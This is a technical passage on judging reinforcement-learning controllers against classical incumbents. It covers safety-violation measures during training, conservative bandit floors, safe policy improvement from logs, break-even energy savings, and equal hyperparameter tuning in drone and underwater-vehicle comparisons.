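Proponents of the cost rate, the average safety cost per step, admit that it has two flaws. A training run with violent swings in safety cost can have the same rate as one with small, steady costs, although the swings are clearly worse. A long training run can also "average away" harm done at the start. Suppose a learning chiller controller has 300 violating steps (25 hours) in its first ten days and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 10.4% measured over ten days, 1.0% over 100 days and 0.3% over a year. The occupants had the same 25 hours of warm rooms in each case, so a report should give the total as well as the rate.

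### Unbroken stretches, overshoot and recovery

Eckel and colleagues designed a measure to address the first flaw. Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) measures the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps. They illustrate it with two paths through a simulated area that has a forbidden zone. Both paths have similar total costs, but one stays in the zone for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. They consider the longer stretch more harmful and less useful for learning, because the path with shorter stretches explores the edge of the zone, where the best permitted route lies.

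The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a part of the training run. Eckel and colleagues use thirds, so that good behaviour later cannot hide a bad start.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length. In episodes of 50 steps, the stretches of 8 and 3 would become 0.16 and 0.06.
3. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes that the controller produced between updates.
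4. Choose a risk level and keep only that share of the batches with the highest values, as CVaR does. Keeping every batch gives the plain EMCC.
5. Average the values that remain.

The third step can distort comparisons. In the experiments, some algorithms collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and others only one. If 10% of episodes contain a long unsafe stretch, about 65% of ten-episode batches contain at least one such stretch, so an algorithm with larger batches gets a worse EMCC from equally safe episodes. EMCC also ignores how far each step exceeds the limit. A single safe step in the middle of a long violation can halve the score.

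*CRAX* measures the size of the excess instead. Its cumulative violation is the average overshoot during training, as a share of the cost limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt$$

Here $\hat{C}(t)$ is the average cost of an episode when the evaluator tests the controller after *t* steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. If the cost is 100 for the first tenth of training and stays below a limit of 25 afterwards, the result is 0.1 × 75/25, or 0.3. A period well below the limit cannot offset an earlier overshoot. But the formula divides by the length of training, so the same early harm counts for less when training is longer, as it does with cost rate. The formula also gives a controller that sits exactly at the limit the same perfect score as one that never has a violation.

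*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) focuses on recovery. It divides training into epochs and counts an epoch as unsafe if its average episode cost exceeds the limit. Violation frequency is the share of unsafe epochs, and time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. Reward preservation is how much return the controller keeps while it recovers.

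Their violation frequency starts counting only after the first 30% of the training budget. That makes sense for studying whether a trained controller keeps drifting across the limit, but a method could violate the limit in each of the first 150 of 500 epochs and still score zero. Average time to safety can improve when a method violates the limit more often. A method with one violation lasting 100 epochs averages 100, and adding twenty one-epoch violations lowers its average to less than 6.

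The table below applies these measures to three imaginary 100-day learning periods at the chiller plant, each with the same total. The limit is 3 violating steps a day, and each day counts as one episode, one batch and one epoch.

| Measure | A: 4 separate steps every day | B: 40 steps in a row on each of the first 10 days | C: 40 steps in a row on one day in 10, from day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total violating steps | 400 | 400 | 400 |
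| Cost rate | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| EMCC, all of training | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| EMCC, first third | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.33 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Violation frequency, all days | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Violation frequency, after day 30 | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Average time to safety | Never recovers | 10 days | 1 day |

A looks best on EMCC and cumulative violation, B on violation frequency after day 30, and C on time to safety. Someone who chooses the measure after training can therefore make any of the three look best. A report can avoid this problem by publishing the safety cost and the longest stretch of violation for each day of the learning period, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

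### How often constrained methods break their limits in training

*CRAX* reports cumulative violation and reward efficiency for four methods on its eight level-1 tasks. Reward efficiency measures learning speed as the area under the training reward curve, scaled so that a method that earned the best final reward from the start would score about 1.

P3O, which had the most wins in the final results (eight), learned faster than both PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID on five of the eight tasks. Its mean efficiency was 0.59, compared with 0.51 and 0.48. FOCOPS was the fastest of the four on three tasks but barely learned on three others. P3O also had the most cumulative violation. No method exceeded the limit on Height or Pathway, but P3O had the worst score on every other task except Circle. An engineer training in a simulator could ignore these violations and take the better final controller, but P3O's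 wins would be a poor reason to choose it for training on a real machine.

PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID differ in the opposite way. Their final results on these tasks are close, but PPOPID had less cumulative violation on every task where either of them exceeded the limit. The likely reason is how each method sets its penalty weight λ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write the standard Lagrangian rule as

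$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 + \alpha \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\big(J_c(\pi_\tau) - d\big)$$

with α as the step size. This is the integral term of a PID loop, applied to the excess safety cost. The weight keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The controller then becomes overcautious, the weight falls for a long time, and the cost climbs past the limit again. PPOPID adds the proportional and derivative terms, which react sooner.

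Zhang and colleagues go further with a rule that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. They measured the share of training that each version of PPO spent above its cost limit on two simulated driving tasks:

| Rule for the penalty weight | Car Push: share of training in violation | Car Push: average cost | Racecar Goal: share of training in violation | Racecar Goal: average cost |
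|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Lagrangian | 68% | 43 | 81% | 54 |
| PID | 62% | 34 | 72% | 49 |
| Zhang and colleagues' rule | 42% | 29 | 47% | 30 |

The shares vary between training runs by 11 to 25 percentage points, so some of the differences are uncertain. Every version still spent more than 40% of its training in violation, although these methods are designed to respect a limit and the standard one was the most reliably safe in *CRAX*'s final results.

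Part of the improvement comes from applying a looser limit at first. Zhang and colleagues' rule starts with a target equal to the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real limit, which keeps the penalty weight from rising sharply at the start. When they removed this gradual target on Racecar Goal, the share of training in violation rose from 33% to 65%. An owner who enforces the full limit from the first day may therefore get more violations in total, at least with methods of this type.

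Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, combine progress and safety in a safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the controller reached its goal without exceeding the cost limit. The count can only rise during training, and because it applies the limit to each episode separately, low-cost episodes cannot offset high-cost ones. In a simulated maze with one room, the best methods were reaching the goal safely in over 80% of episodes by the end of training. With three rooms, only Girstl and colleagues' new method exceeded 30%, although they had tuned it for the task and left most competitors on default settings. The count ignores extreme values by design. With their limit of 5, episodes with costs of 6 and 600 are both left out, which makes the measure steady but unsuitable where severity matters.

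### The incumbent as a floor

All these measures describe losses after they happen. Other research tries to guarantee in advance that a learner will never do much worse than the incumbent. It began with bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but cannot afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. Let $\mu_0$ be the incumbent's average reward per round, and let $G_t$ be the sum of the average rewards of the options chosen in the first *t* rounds. After every round, the learner must satisfy

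$$G_t \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, \mu_0$$

with α = 0.1 in this example. The difference between the two sides is a budget for experiments. If the incumbent earns 1 unit a day, every day with the incumbent adds 0.1 to the budget. A trial day that earns 0.8 uses up 0.1, and one that earns nothing uses up 0.9, so nine ordinary days pay for one total failure.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the option that could plausibly have the highest average reward. It then works out a pessimistic estimate of the budget after trying that option. If the estimate is at least zero, it goes ahead, and otherwise it uses the incumbent for that round. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the requirement holds in every round and the total reward lost compared with always using the best option is at most of the order of

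$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

Here *n* is the number of rounds, *K* the number of alternatives to the incumbent, and *L* a term that grows only logarithmically with *n*. An ordinary bandit algorithm already incurs the first part of the loss. The floor adds the second part, which doubles when α falls from 10% to 5%. The paper also proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a loss of the order of K/(αμ₀). A simpler plan, which uses the incumbent alone until the budget can cover all later experiments, loses much more because it multiplies the first part by about 1/(αμ₀).

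The proof assumes that each option's average reward is between 0 and 1 and never changes, that random variation is independent between rounds and rarely extreme, and that today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's rewards. A chiller plant violates several of these assumptions. The learner doesn't need to know the incumbent's average reward in advance, since it can estimate it with little extra loss. A floor set as a percentage of the incumbent's reward doesn't work when rewards are negative. If the reward is the negative of energy use and the incumbent scores −100, a floor of 90% of that is −90, which would require the learner to use 10% less energy than the incumbent from the start. For energy, the constraint should instead cap the learner's total use at (1 + α) times what the incumbent would have used.

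A cumulative floor also allows long failures late in training. After a year with the incumbent, the budget in the example is 36.5 units, enough for 40 days in a row that earn nothing. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) prevents this by applying the floor to the expected reward of every episode, so the learner cannot carry over budget from earlier episodes. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the floor to each choice. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the reward actually received, whereas Wu and colleagues apply it only to the underlying averages. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows an incumbent that chooses differently in different circumstances, as any real rule set does.

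Control problems are harder than bandits because actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that never doing worse than the incumbent while learning is "impossible to achieve". A trial policy can leave the system in a bad state from which even the incumbent recovers slowly. If a learned controller lets a building warm up overnight to save electricity, handing control back to the old rules at 9:00 won't cool the rooms right away. A fallback controller therefore limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it, and a learner needs a larger reserve before it experiments.

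These floors apply to reward, so they do not guarantee safety. A learner could stay within 10% of the incumbent's energy use and still break the temperature limit every afternoon. Ray and colleagues reject a minimum return as a definition of safety because it mixes performance and safety requirements. Reward floors and safety constraints also apply at different times. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that a conservative floor restricts the learning algorithm, while a constrained decision problem restricts which policy counts as optimal. An owner who trains on site needs both, and the floor should cover violations as well as energy.

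### Learning from the incumbent's records

Learning only from the incumbent's logs avoids experiments on the plant. The aim is then safe policy improvement, which means finding a new policy that is very likely to perform at least about as well as the incumbent.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, do this by counting. For every combination of state and action, they count how often it occurs in the logs. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability of taking that action. Everywhere else, it is free to choose whatever looks best according to a model fitted to the logs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy π satisfies

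$$J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi_b) - \zeta$$

where $\pi_b$ is the incumbent and ζ is the permitted shortfall. The guarantee assumes a finite number of states and actions, dynamics that don't change, and access to the incumbent's own action probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, remove the last assumption by estimating those probabilities from the data, which would help in plants where operators often override the rules by hand. They found little loss of performance compared with knowing the incumbent exactly.

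The amount of data that such proofs require can be absurd. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result in which the learner may optimise freely once every combination has occurred at least

$$N = 8\left(\frac{V_{\max}}{\zeta\,(1-\gamma)}\right)^{2}\left(m\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2mk}{\delta}\right)$$

times, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, γ the discount factor, *m* the number of states and *k* the number of actions. Take a toy plant with only 10 states and 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 5% and a shortfall of 10% of $V_{\max}$. Every combination then needs about 4.6 million records. At one record every five minutes, covering all 40 would take at least 1,700 years.

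Copying the incumbent where data are scarce relaxes this, because the engineer can then choose the threshold. A lower threshold gives the learner more freedom but a weaker guarantee. Laroche and colleagues tested their method on small simulated problems, repeating the whole procedure 100,000 times with fresh data. It did better than existing methods on both the mean and the worst 1% of results. A variant without the guarantee was often safer still, so the proof is a poor guide to which version works best in practice.

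A rule-based incumbent that always takes the same action in the same state produces no data on the alternatives, so every alternative has a count of zero and the safe new policy is the same as the old one. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* also notes that an incumbent's data may be informative about only a limited range of choices. The logs become useful if operators have varied the settings in the past or if the owner permits small deliberate changes, though deliberate changes bring back some of the exploration that the method was supposed to avoid.

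### When the savings catch up

Energy losses during learning are easier to handle than violations, because later savings can offset them. Suppose the incumbent would use 10,000 kWh every day, and a learned controller uses 5% more than that for its first 60 days and 10% less from then on. During learning, the controller uses an extra 500 kWh a day, or 30,000 kWh in total. It then saves 1,000 kWh a day, so it needs 30 days to make up the loss. At the end of day 90 the net saving is zero, although a report on only the final controller would give a saving of 10%.

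In general, if learning takes $T_L$ days with an extra use of *x* and the later saving is *s*, the break-even day and the average saving up to day *T* are

$$T_{\text{even}} = T_L\left(1 + \frac{x}{s}\right), \qquad \bar{s}(T) = s - (s + x)\,\frac{T_L}{T}$$

| Day | Average saving since day 1 |
|---|---|
| 60 | −5% |
| 90 | 0% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 180 | 5% |
| 365 | 7.5% |

The average saving approaches 10% but never reaches it. If the plant runs for only 120 days a year and the controller must relearn each season, the saving stays at 2.5%. A controller that learns once and then runs for ten years would average 9.8%. The controller's expected life, and whether equipment changes will force it to relearn, therefore belong next to the headline figure.

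The energy wasted during learning also depends on the season. If the plant uses half as much energy in spring, learning then wastes only 15,000 kWh, and the savings from 15 full summer days make up for it. But the controller will then be running in a heatwave before it has any data from one.

Violations don't cancel out in the same way. Fewer warm afternoons next summer may make up for this summer's discomfort, but they won't repair a compressor that the controller wore out while learning. Reports need to list energy use and violations during learning separately, and compare the violations with those expected from the incumbent over the same days.

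### Moving the learning into a simulator

Most learned controllers avoid these losses by training in simulation. Ray and colleagues attributed most of RL's successes to simulators, where bad actions have no real consequences. They expected more training to eventually move to real systems, because some systems, especially those involving people, are too hard to simulate well.

Computation can be a small part of what it takes to train a controller. On *CRAX*'s Reach task, a PPO training run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes on a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and one with SAC took 41 minutes. Those figures are for a two-link arm in software built for speed, and a detailed building model may run far more slowly. Tuning also multiplies the time, since testing 20 settings with ten seeds each takes 200 runs, or about 43 hours even at 13 minutes a run.

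Building the model often costs more. In the earlier example, a 10% saving was worth 40,000 euros a year. If an engineer's time to build and check a simulator of the plant costs 30,000 euros, the controller must run for nine months to recover that money. If ten plants can share the model, the cost is 3,000 euros per plant, which takes about four weeks to recover. A company with one unusual plant and a company with hundreds of similar ones can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same controller.

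Training in simulation still leaves transfer error, the loss of performance or safety when the real plant differs from the model. If the simulator overestimates how much heat the cooling towers can remove, the controller will start too few chillers on the first hot day, even if it was safe in a million simulated days. Engineers then spend weeks correcting the model or retraining the controller, and for the owner those weeks are effectively a learning phase.

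Controllers that first learned without safety limits can be especially hard to correct. *CRAX* tested this by training PPO on the hardest version of some tasks with no penalty for unsafe steps, then continuing with a constrained method. This helped on Pathway, but on Reach every method except FOCOPS ended up above the cost limit. Both stages used the same simulator, so the result covers the change of objective but not the added difficulty of moving to a real machine.

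A report on a controller trained in simulation should count energy and violations from the day the controller first operates the plant, including any period of commissioning and correction. Leaving out the first weeks on site because the software had already trained would make the controller look safer than it was. Violations inside the simulator belong in a separate column, since adding them to the site's count would make the controller look dangerous.

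## Experiments that give both controllers equal tuning

A learned controller needs tuning as well as training. Engineers choose its learning rate, network size and penalty weights, usually by training it many times with different values and keeping the best result. The incumbent has settings too, such as the gains of a PID loop or the thresholds in a rule set. If one controller gets far more tuning attempts than the other, it can win without being a better method.

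Suppose every randomly chosen setting gives a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected best score from *n* attempts is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If each tuning attempt is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, the best of 100 attempts averages about 0.99 and a single attempt averages 0.5. A method given 100 attempts would beat an identical method given one in 100 of every 101 comparisons. In a chiller plant where settings are equally likely to save anywhere from 0 to 10% of the energy, the best of 20 attempts would save 9.5% on average and the best of three would save 7.5%, so a controller could appear to beat an exact copy of itself by two percentage points.

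A few attempts close most of the gap in this example because good settings are common. If only one setting in 50 works well, ten attempts have an 18% chance of finding one, 50 have a 64% chance, and about 150 have a 95% chance.

A controller that gets more tuning attempts also has more chances to score well by luck. If every setting were equally good and scores differed only because of the random seed, the best of 100 attempts would still usually score higher than the best of three. An evaluator can remove this effect by rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only those runs.

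### Reporting a score for each budget

Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, argue that a claim about which method is better should state the tuning budget, meaning the trials, computation and expert time spent on choosing settings. They work on language software, but their method applies to any system with settings. If a researcher has tried several random settings, the scores *v* from those trials are enough to estimate the expected best score from a smaller number of trials *n*:

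$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\left[\hat P(V \le v)^n - \hat P(V < v)^n\right]$$

Here $\hat P(V \le v)$ is the share of trials that scored *v* or less, and the bracketed term is the estimated probability that *v* is the best score among *n* trials. If four trials of a chiller controller save 2%, 4%, 6% and 10%, the expected best saving is 5.5% for one trial, 7.1% for two and 8.6% for four.

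The last figure is below the 10% that the best of the four trials achieved, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the estimate is biased and derives an unbiased alternative. For two attempts, averaging the better result over all six possible pairs of trials removes the bias and gives 7.7%. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. An unbiased estimate can vary so much between samples that the worse model comes out ahead more often. These estimates all assume random search, so they don't describe tuning by an engineer who looks at each result before choosing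 the next setting.

Which method performs better can depend on how much tuning each receives. Card and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical method, with a neural network at classifying text by sentiment, using 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy when fewer than ten settings were tried, and the neural network was better with more. In another of their comparisons, the best of three text classifiers depended on whether the researcher had two hours, one day or ten days of computing time.

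Unequal tuning budgets confound a comparison when the controller with the larger budget wins. If an RL controller with a thousand training runs beats a PID loop tuned for an afternoon, the cause could be the method, the extra tuning or both. More work on the PID loop would not change the conclusion if it had already won.

### Equal attempts can be unequal effort

Giving both methods the same number of trials can be unfair, because trials of different methods take different amounts of computation. In the sentiment experiment, training logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, and training the neural network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor. One attempt with the network took as long as 25 attempts with logistic regression. The difference can be much larger for controllers, because testing a PID gain takes one simulated run, while testing an RL learning rate takes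 a full training run.

Equal computing time doesn't fully solve the problem either, because engineers have tuned PID loops for decades and know roughly where good gains lie. Twenty attempts within a sensible range may work as well as hundreds in a range chosen blindly. Card and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, partly because nobody can measure how much past experience went into narrowing the range. They recommend full reporting instead, which lets readers judge the imbalance.

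Some methods also need more tuning for each new task. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this as the difference between tuning separately for every environment and using the best single setting for all of them:

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

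Here *E* is the set of environments, *h* is a setting and Γ(*e*, *h*) is its score in environment *e*, rescaled so that scores can be compared across environments. A made-up example with two buildings shows the calculation.

| Setting | Score in building 1 | Score in building 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Tuning each building separately gives an average of 0.90, with setting A in building 1 and setting B in building 2. The best single setting is C, which averages 0.75, so the sensitivity Φ is 0.15. A vendor that demonstrates 0.90 in two individually tuned buildings and then ships one standard configuration would deliver 0.75.

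Adkins and colleagues tested the RL algorithm PPO and six variants on five simulated robots. For each algorithm, they tried five values for each of four settings (625 combinations) and ran each combination 200 times on each robot, for a total of over 4.3 million training runs. None of the variants clearly improved performance while reducing sensitivity to the settings. Three variants rescale PPO's estimates of how much better an action is than average. All three raised the tuned score but also made PPO more sensitive to its settings, and for two of them sensitivity increased more than performance. Earlier work had presented several of these changes as making RL easier to tune.

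The result depends on the robots and on the values tested, and adding easy environments could make a method look less sensitive. The five robots were fairly similar, yet PPO still needed different settings for them, and buildings and factories probably differ more than the robots did.

### One setting that changed a benchmark's leader

The *CRAX* benchmark shows how much one setting can matter. Its main results used a software package's default settings, which the package's developers had tuned for walking robots without safety limits. A separate sweep changed one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds per value.

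The most influential setting was PPO's clip, which limits how far a single update can change the policy. On the easiest version of the Push task, lowering the clip from 0.3 to 0.1 had these effects after 300 million training steps:

| Method | Reward, clip 0.3 | Safety cost | Reward, clip 0.1 | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
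| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | 24.2 | No clip setting | No clip setting |

FOCOPS led comfortably with the default clip, but with a clip of 0.1 the other three methods each earned about 60% more reward than FOCOPS. Three seeds are too few for precise estimates, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large jump in three methods at once.

P3O has the highest reward in the new ranking, but its safety cost is slightly over the limit of 25, as is PPOPID's. Under a strict safety-first rule, the winner changes from FOCOPS to PPO-Lagrangian. Both excesses are so small that three more seeds could easily reverse them.

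In a longer sweep of 500 million steps, reducing FOCOPS's penalty on large policy changes raised its reward on Push from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0. This closed much of its gap with the three PPO-based methods, so improving only those methods would have exaggerated their advantage.

A setting that seems unrelated to safety can also determine whether a method meets its safety limit. On the Reach task, the lower clip raised P3O's reward from 28.9 to 116.4 and cut its safety cost from 32.2 to 22.1, which made an unsafe controller safe. Across the sweep, reward depended more on the general RL settings than on the safety-specific ones, so a researcher who tunes only the new safety mechanism could miss most of the possible improvement.

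On Push, PPO-Lagrangian scored 25.3, 74.7 and 81.2 with clips of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The lowest clip tested gave the best result, so the best value may be lower still. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a plot of performance against a setting can miss the best value, or make a method look more sensitive than it is, if the researcher tests the wrong range or too few values. Sweeping one setting at a time also misses values that work well only in combination.

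### A drone controller tuned on its rival's reward

Kunapuli and colleagues' drone study is the most detailed attempt to tune a learned and a classical controller equally. In simulation, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) started some distance from a moving target and had to follow its position and heading. The study tested an ordinary quadrotor and one with a rigid arm, whose tip had to follow the target.

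The classical method was a geometric controller, which has two nested feedback loops. The outer loop compares the drone's position and velocity with the target's and calculates the acceleration needed. A quadrotor accelerates sideways by tilting, so this acceleration determines the angle to which the inner loop turns the drone. The learned controller was a neural network with about 276,000 parameters, trained with PPO on 200 million simulated steps in roughly half an hour.

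Kunapuli and colleagues identified three ways in which earlier comparisons had favoured RL:

- **Objective:** RL maximised the score used in the comparison, while engineers tuned the geometric controller by hand until it seemed good enough.
- **Task data:** RL often trained on moving paths, while engineers tuned the geometric controller on hovering and then tested it on moving paths.
- **Knowledge of the future path:** RL often received the upcoming target positions, while the geometric controller ran without the terms that use them.

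To correct the first two, an automatic search tuned the geometric controller's eight gains on the same reward and paths used to train the RL controller. Both controllers also received the next ten target positions. The table shows how the geometric controller performed on the drone with an arm when it lost each of these advantages. The best RL controller scored 13.62 out of a maximum reward of 15.

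| Version of the geometric controller | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Automatic tuning on moving paths, with the future path | 13.79 |
| Automatic tuning on hovering, with the future path | 13.70 |
| Hand tuning on moving paths, with the future path | 13.49 |
| Automatic tuning on moving paths, without the future path | 11.94 |

Hand tuning alone reduced performance by only 0.30, but that was enough to change the winner. Withholding the future path reduced it by 1.85, about six times as much. RL had a similar drop without the path, to 11.56. The information available during operation can therefore matter more than the number of tuning attempts. In a building, an RL controller with a weather forecast could beat a rule set without one even if both had perfect settings.

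In the main comparison, both controllers had all three advantages. Each figure below is an average over 1,000 simulated flights, with the standard deviation across flights. Position error is a root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Vehicle and controller | Reward | Position error (m) | Heading error (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, RL | 14.20 ± 0.48 | 0.119 ± 0.05 | 0.274 ± 0.15 |
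| Quadrotor, geometric | 13.45 ± 1.61 | 0.158 ± 0.20 | 0.483 ± 0.29 |
| With arm, RL | 13.62 ± 1.28 | 0.118 ± 0.05 | 0.487 ± 0.26 |
| With arm, geometric | 13.79 ± 1.28 | 0.136 ± 0.10 | 0.405 ± 0.29 |

The paper says that the geometric controller "outperforms RL on the reward objective", but these figures show that only for the drone with an arm. On the ordinary quadrotor, RL had the higher reward and the smaller errors. The difference in reward with the arm is about three standard errors, so it is probably real for these two controllers. The 1,000 trials are repeated flights of finished controllers, so they don't show how much retraining or retuning the controllers would change the result.

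On the ordinary quadrotor, the standard deviation of the geometric controller's position error was four times the RL controller's and larger than the geometric controller's average error. Because an error can't be negative, this means a minority of flights had much larger errors than the rest. An owner who cares about worst cases might give those flights more weight than the four-centimetre difference in average error.

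The length of each flight also affects the result. RL recovered faster from a bad starting position but then stayed slightly off target, while the geometric controller's error shrank to zero. Short flights therefore favour RL and long flights favour the geometric controller.

A ball-catching test showed the difference in speed. The drone with an arm had to reach the spot where a thrown ball would land, and the time it had to get there varied.

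| Time available | 0.79 s | 1.09 s | 1.53 s | 1.99 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, observing the arm's tip | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| RL, observing the centre of mass | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Geometric controller | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The figures are shares of balls caught. With almost two seconds available, the geometric controller did about as well as RL, catching 0.97 against 0.99. At the shortest time it caught 0.30, against 0.65 for RL. The geometric controller observes the drone's centre of mass rather than the tip of the arm, but this does not seem to explain the gap, because RL with the same limitation (middle row) still caught 0.72 at the shortest time. Kunapuli and colleagues suggest that the nested loops themselves limit very fast manoeuvres.

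RL was far more sensitive than the geometric controller to effects missing from the simulator. Real motors take time to change speed and have a maximum thrust. An RL controller trained without these effects scored 2.9 when the evaluation included them, while a geometric controller tuned in the same simplified simulator scored 12.7. RL had probably learned to switch the motors abruptly between extremes, which real motors can't do. When trained with the motor effects, RL scored 13.1, slightly more than either version of the geometric controller.

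Uncertainty about the vehicle had the opposite effect. When the drone's mass, inertia and thrust varied randomly within a 20% range, and both controllers had been prepared for that range, RL scored 13.6 and the geometric controller 12.2. RL can adapt its behaviour to variation that the training simulator contains, whereas the geometric controller's eight gains leave little room for adjustment. Variation that the simulator's designers did not anticipate is still a danger for RL.

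These experiments equalise the objective, the data and the information, but not the whole tuning budget. The paper doesn't report how many attempts the search for the eight gains involved, or how many hours people spent on the RL design. That design included gradually tightening the position tolerance during training, which Kunapuli and colleagues found essential for both agility and accuracy. The study shows that a fairer procedure can shrink or reverse a difference in tracking performance. It doesn't show which controller is safer, because it doesn't report how often either one violated a constraint, such as a maximum tilt or a minimum distance from an obstacle.

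### Eleven controllers for an underwater vehicle

*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) describes five RL algorithms and six other controllers for a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The results cover only four of the RL algorithms because the team lost the evaluation files for the fifth. Every controller used the same simulated vehicle and calculated position error in the same way. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached the end of the route without hitting anything, flipping over, coming within one metre of the pipe, leaving the permitted area or running out of time.

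| Controller | Successful runs out of 30 | Main safety failures | Tracking error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 30 | None | 0.146 |
| TRPO | 30 | None | 0.142 |
| PID | 30 | None | 0.215 |
| Feedback linearisation | 30 | None | 0.231 |
| MPC | 24 | Too close to the pipe in 2 runs | 0.177 |
| DDPG | 19 | Flipped in 9 runs | 0.375 |
| TD3 | 0 | None | 0.055 |

TD3, an RL algorithm, had the lowest tracking error but never finished the route. It followed the first half almost perfectly, then stopped at the only corner. It would rank first on tracking error but tie with PPO on safety failures.

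The best RL controllers tracked the pipeline more accurately than PID, but the experiment can't show which is more reliable. A controller that succeeds in all 30 runs could still have a failure rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

MPC's poor result is weak evidence about MPC in general. Its planner used the same equations as the simulator and started each search from a plan made by feedback linearisation, a method that cancels the vehicle's known forces and then applies simple feedback. Feedback linearisation succeeded in every run on its own, so a well-tuned planner starting from those plans should not have done worse. Each plan contained 160 numbers (eight thrusters over 20 steps), but the planner searched for them with only two rounds of 256 samples. The planning problem also didn't include the one-metre limit as a constraint, so the comparison didn't test MPC's ability to handle constraints,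 which is one of the main reasons for choosing it.

Chin and colleagues attribute any difference in performance to the control law because the controllers share the same guidance and thruster calculations, but this overlooks differences in tuning effort and in the knowledge built into each controller. The designers wrote the fuzzy-logic controller's table of 25 rules once and used it unchanged for all six directions of control. Another baseline, a small network, was trained to copy the PID controller, so it wasn't an independent competitor. Feedback linearisation used the simulator's exact equations, but such exact equations wouldn't be available for a real vehicle.

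Even the RL algorithms had different training budgets. PPO first reached a 90% success rate after 10.5 million training steps, but TD3's training ended at 9.0 million and DDPG's at 3.0 million. TD3 still used more computing time than PPO, training for 75 minutes rather than nine. More steps might not have kept TD3 from stopping at the corner, but the experiment can't rule out that they would have.

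### Testing what neither controller was tuned for

A broader comparison, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026), tested four RL controllers against a classical baseline on several kinds of problem, including flexible machines, marine vehicles and drones. It standardised tuning and computational budgets as well as the models, rewards and tests. Classical control remained competitive in accuracy, simplicity and reliability under several conditions, while RL had advantages in some nonlinear, constrained and uncertain ones. When the equipment reached its limits and the system also behaved in ways the model left out, only the learned controllers stayed stable.

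That last result seems to contradict the motor test of Kunapuli and colleagues, in which RL's performance collapsed while the geometric controller kept working. The systems, baselines and missing effects differed, so both results can be correct. Together they are a good reason not to expect either family of methods to be generally more robust.

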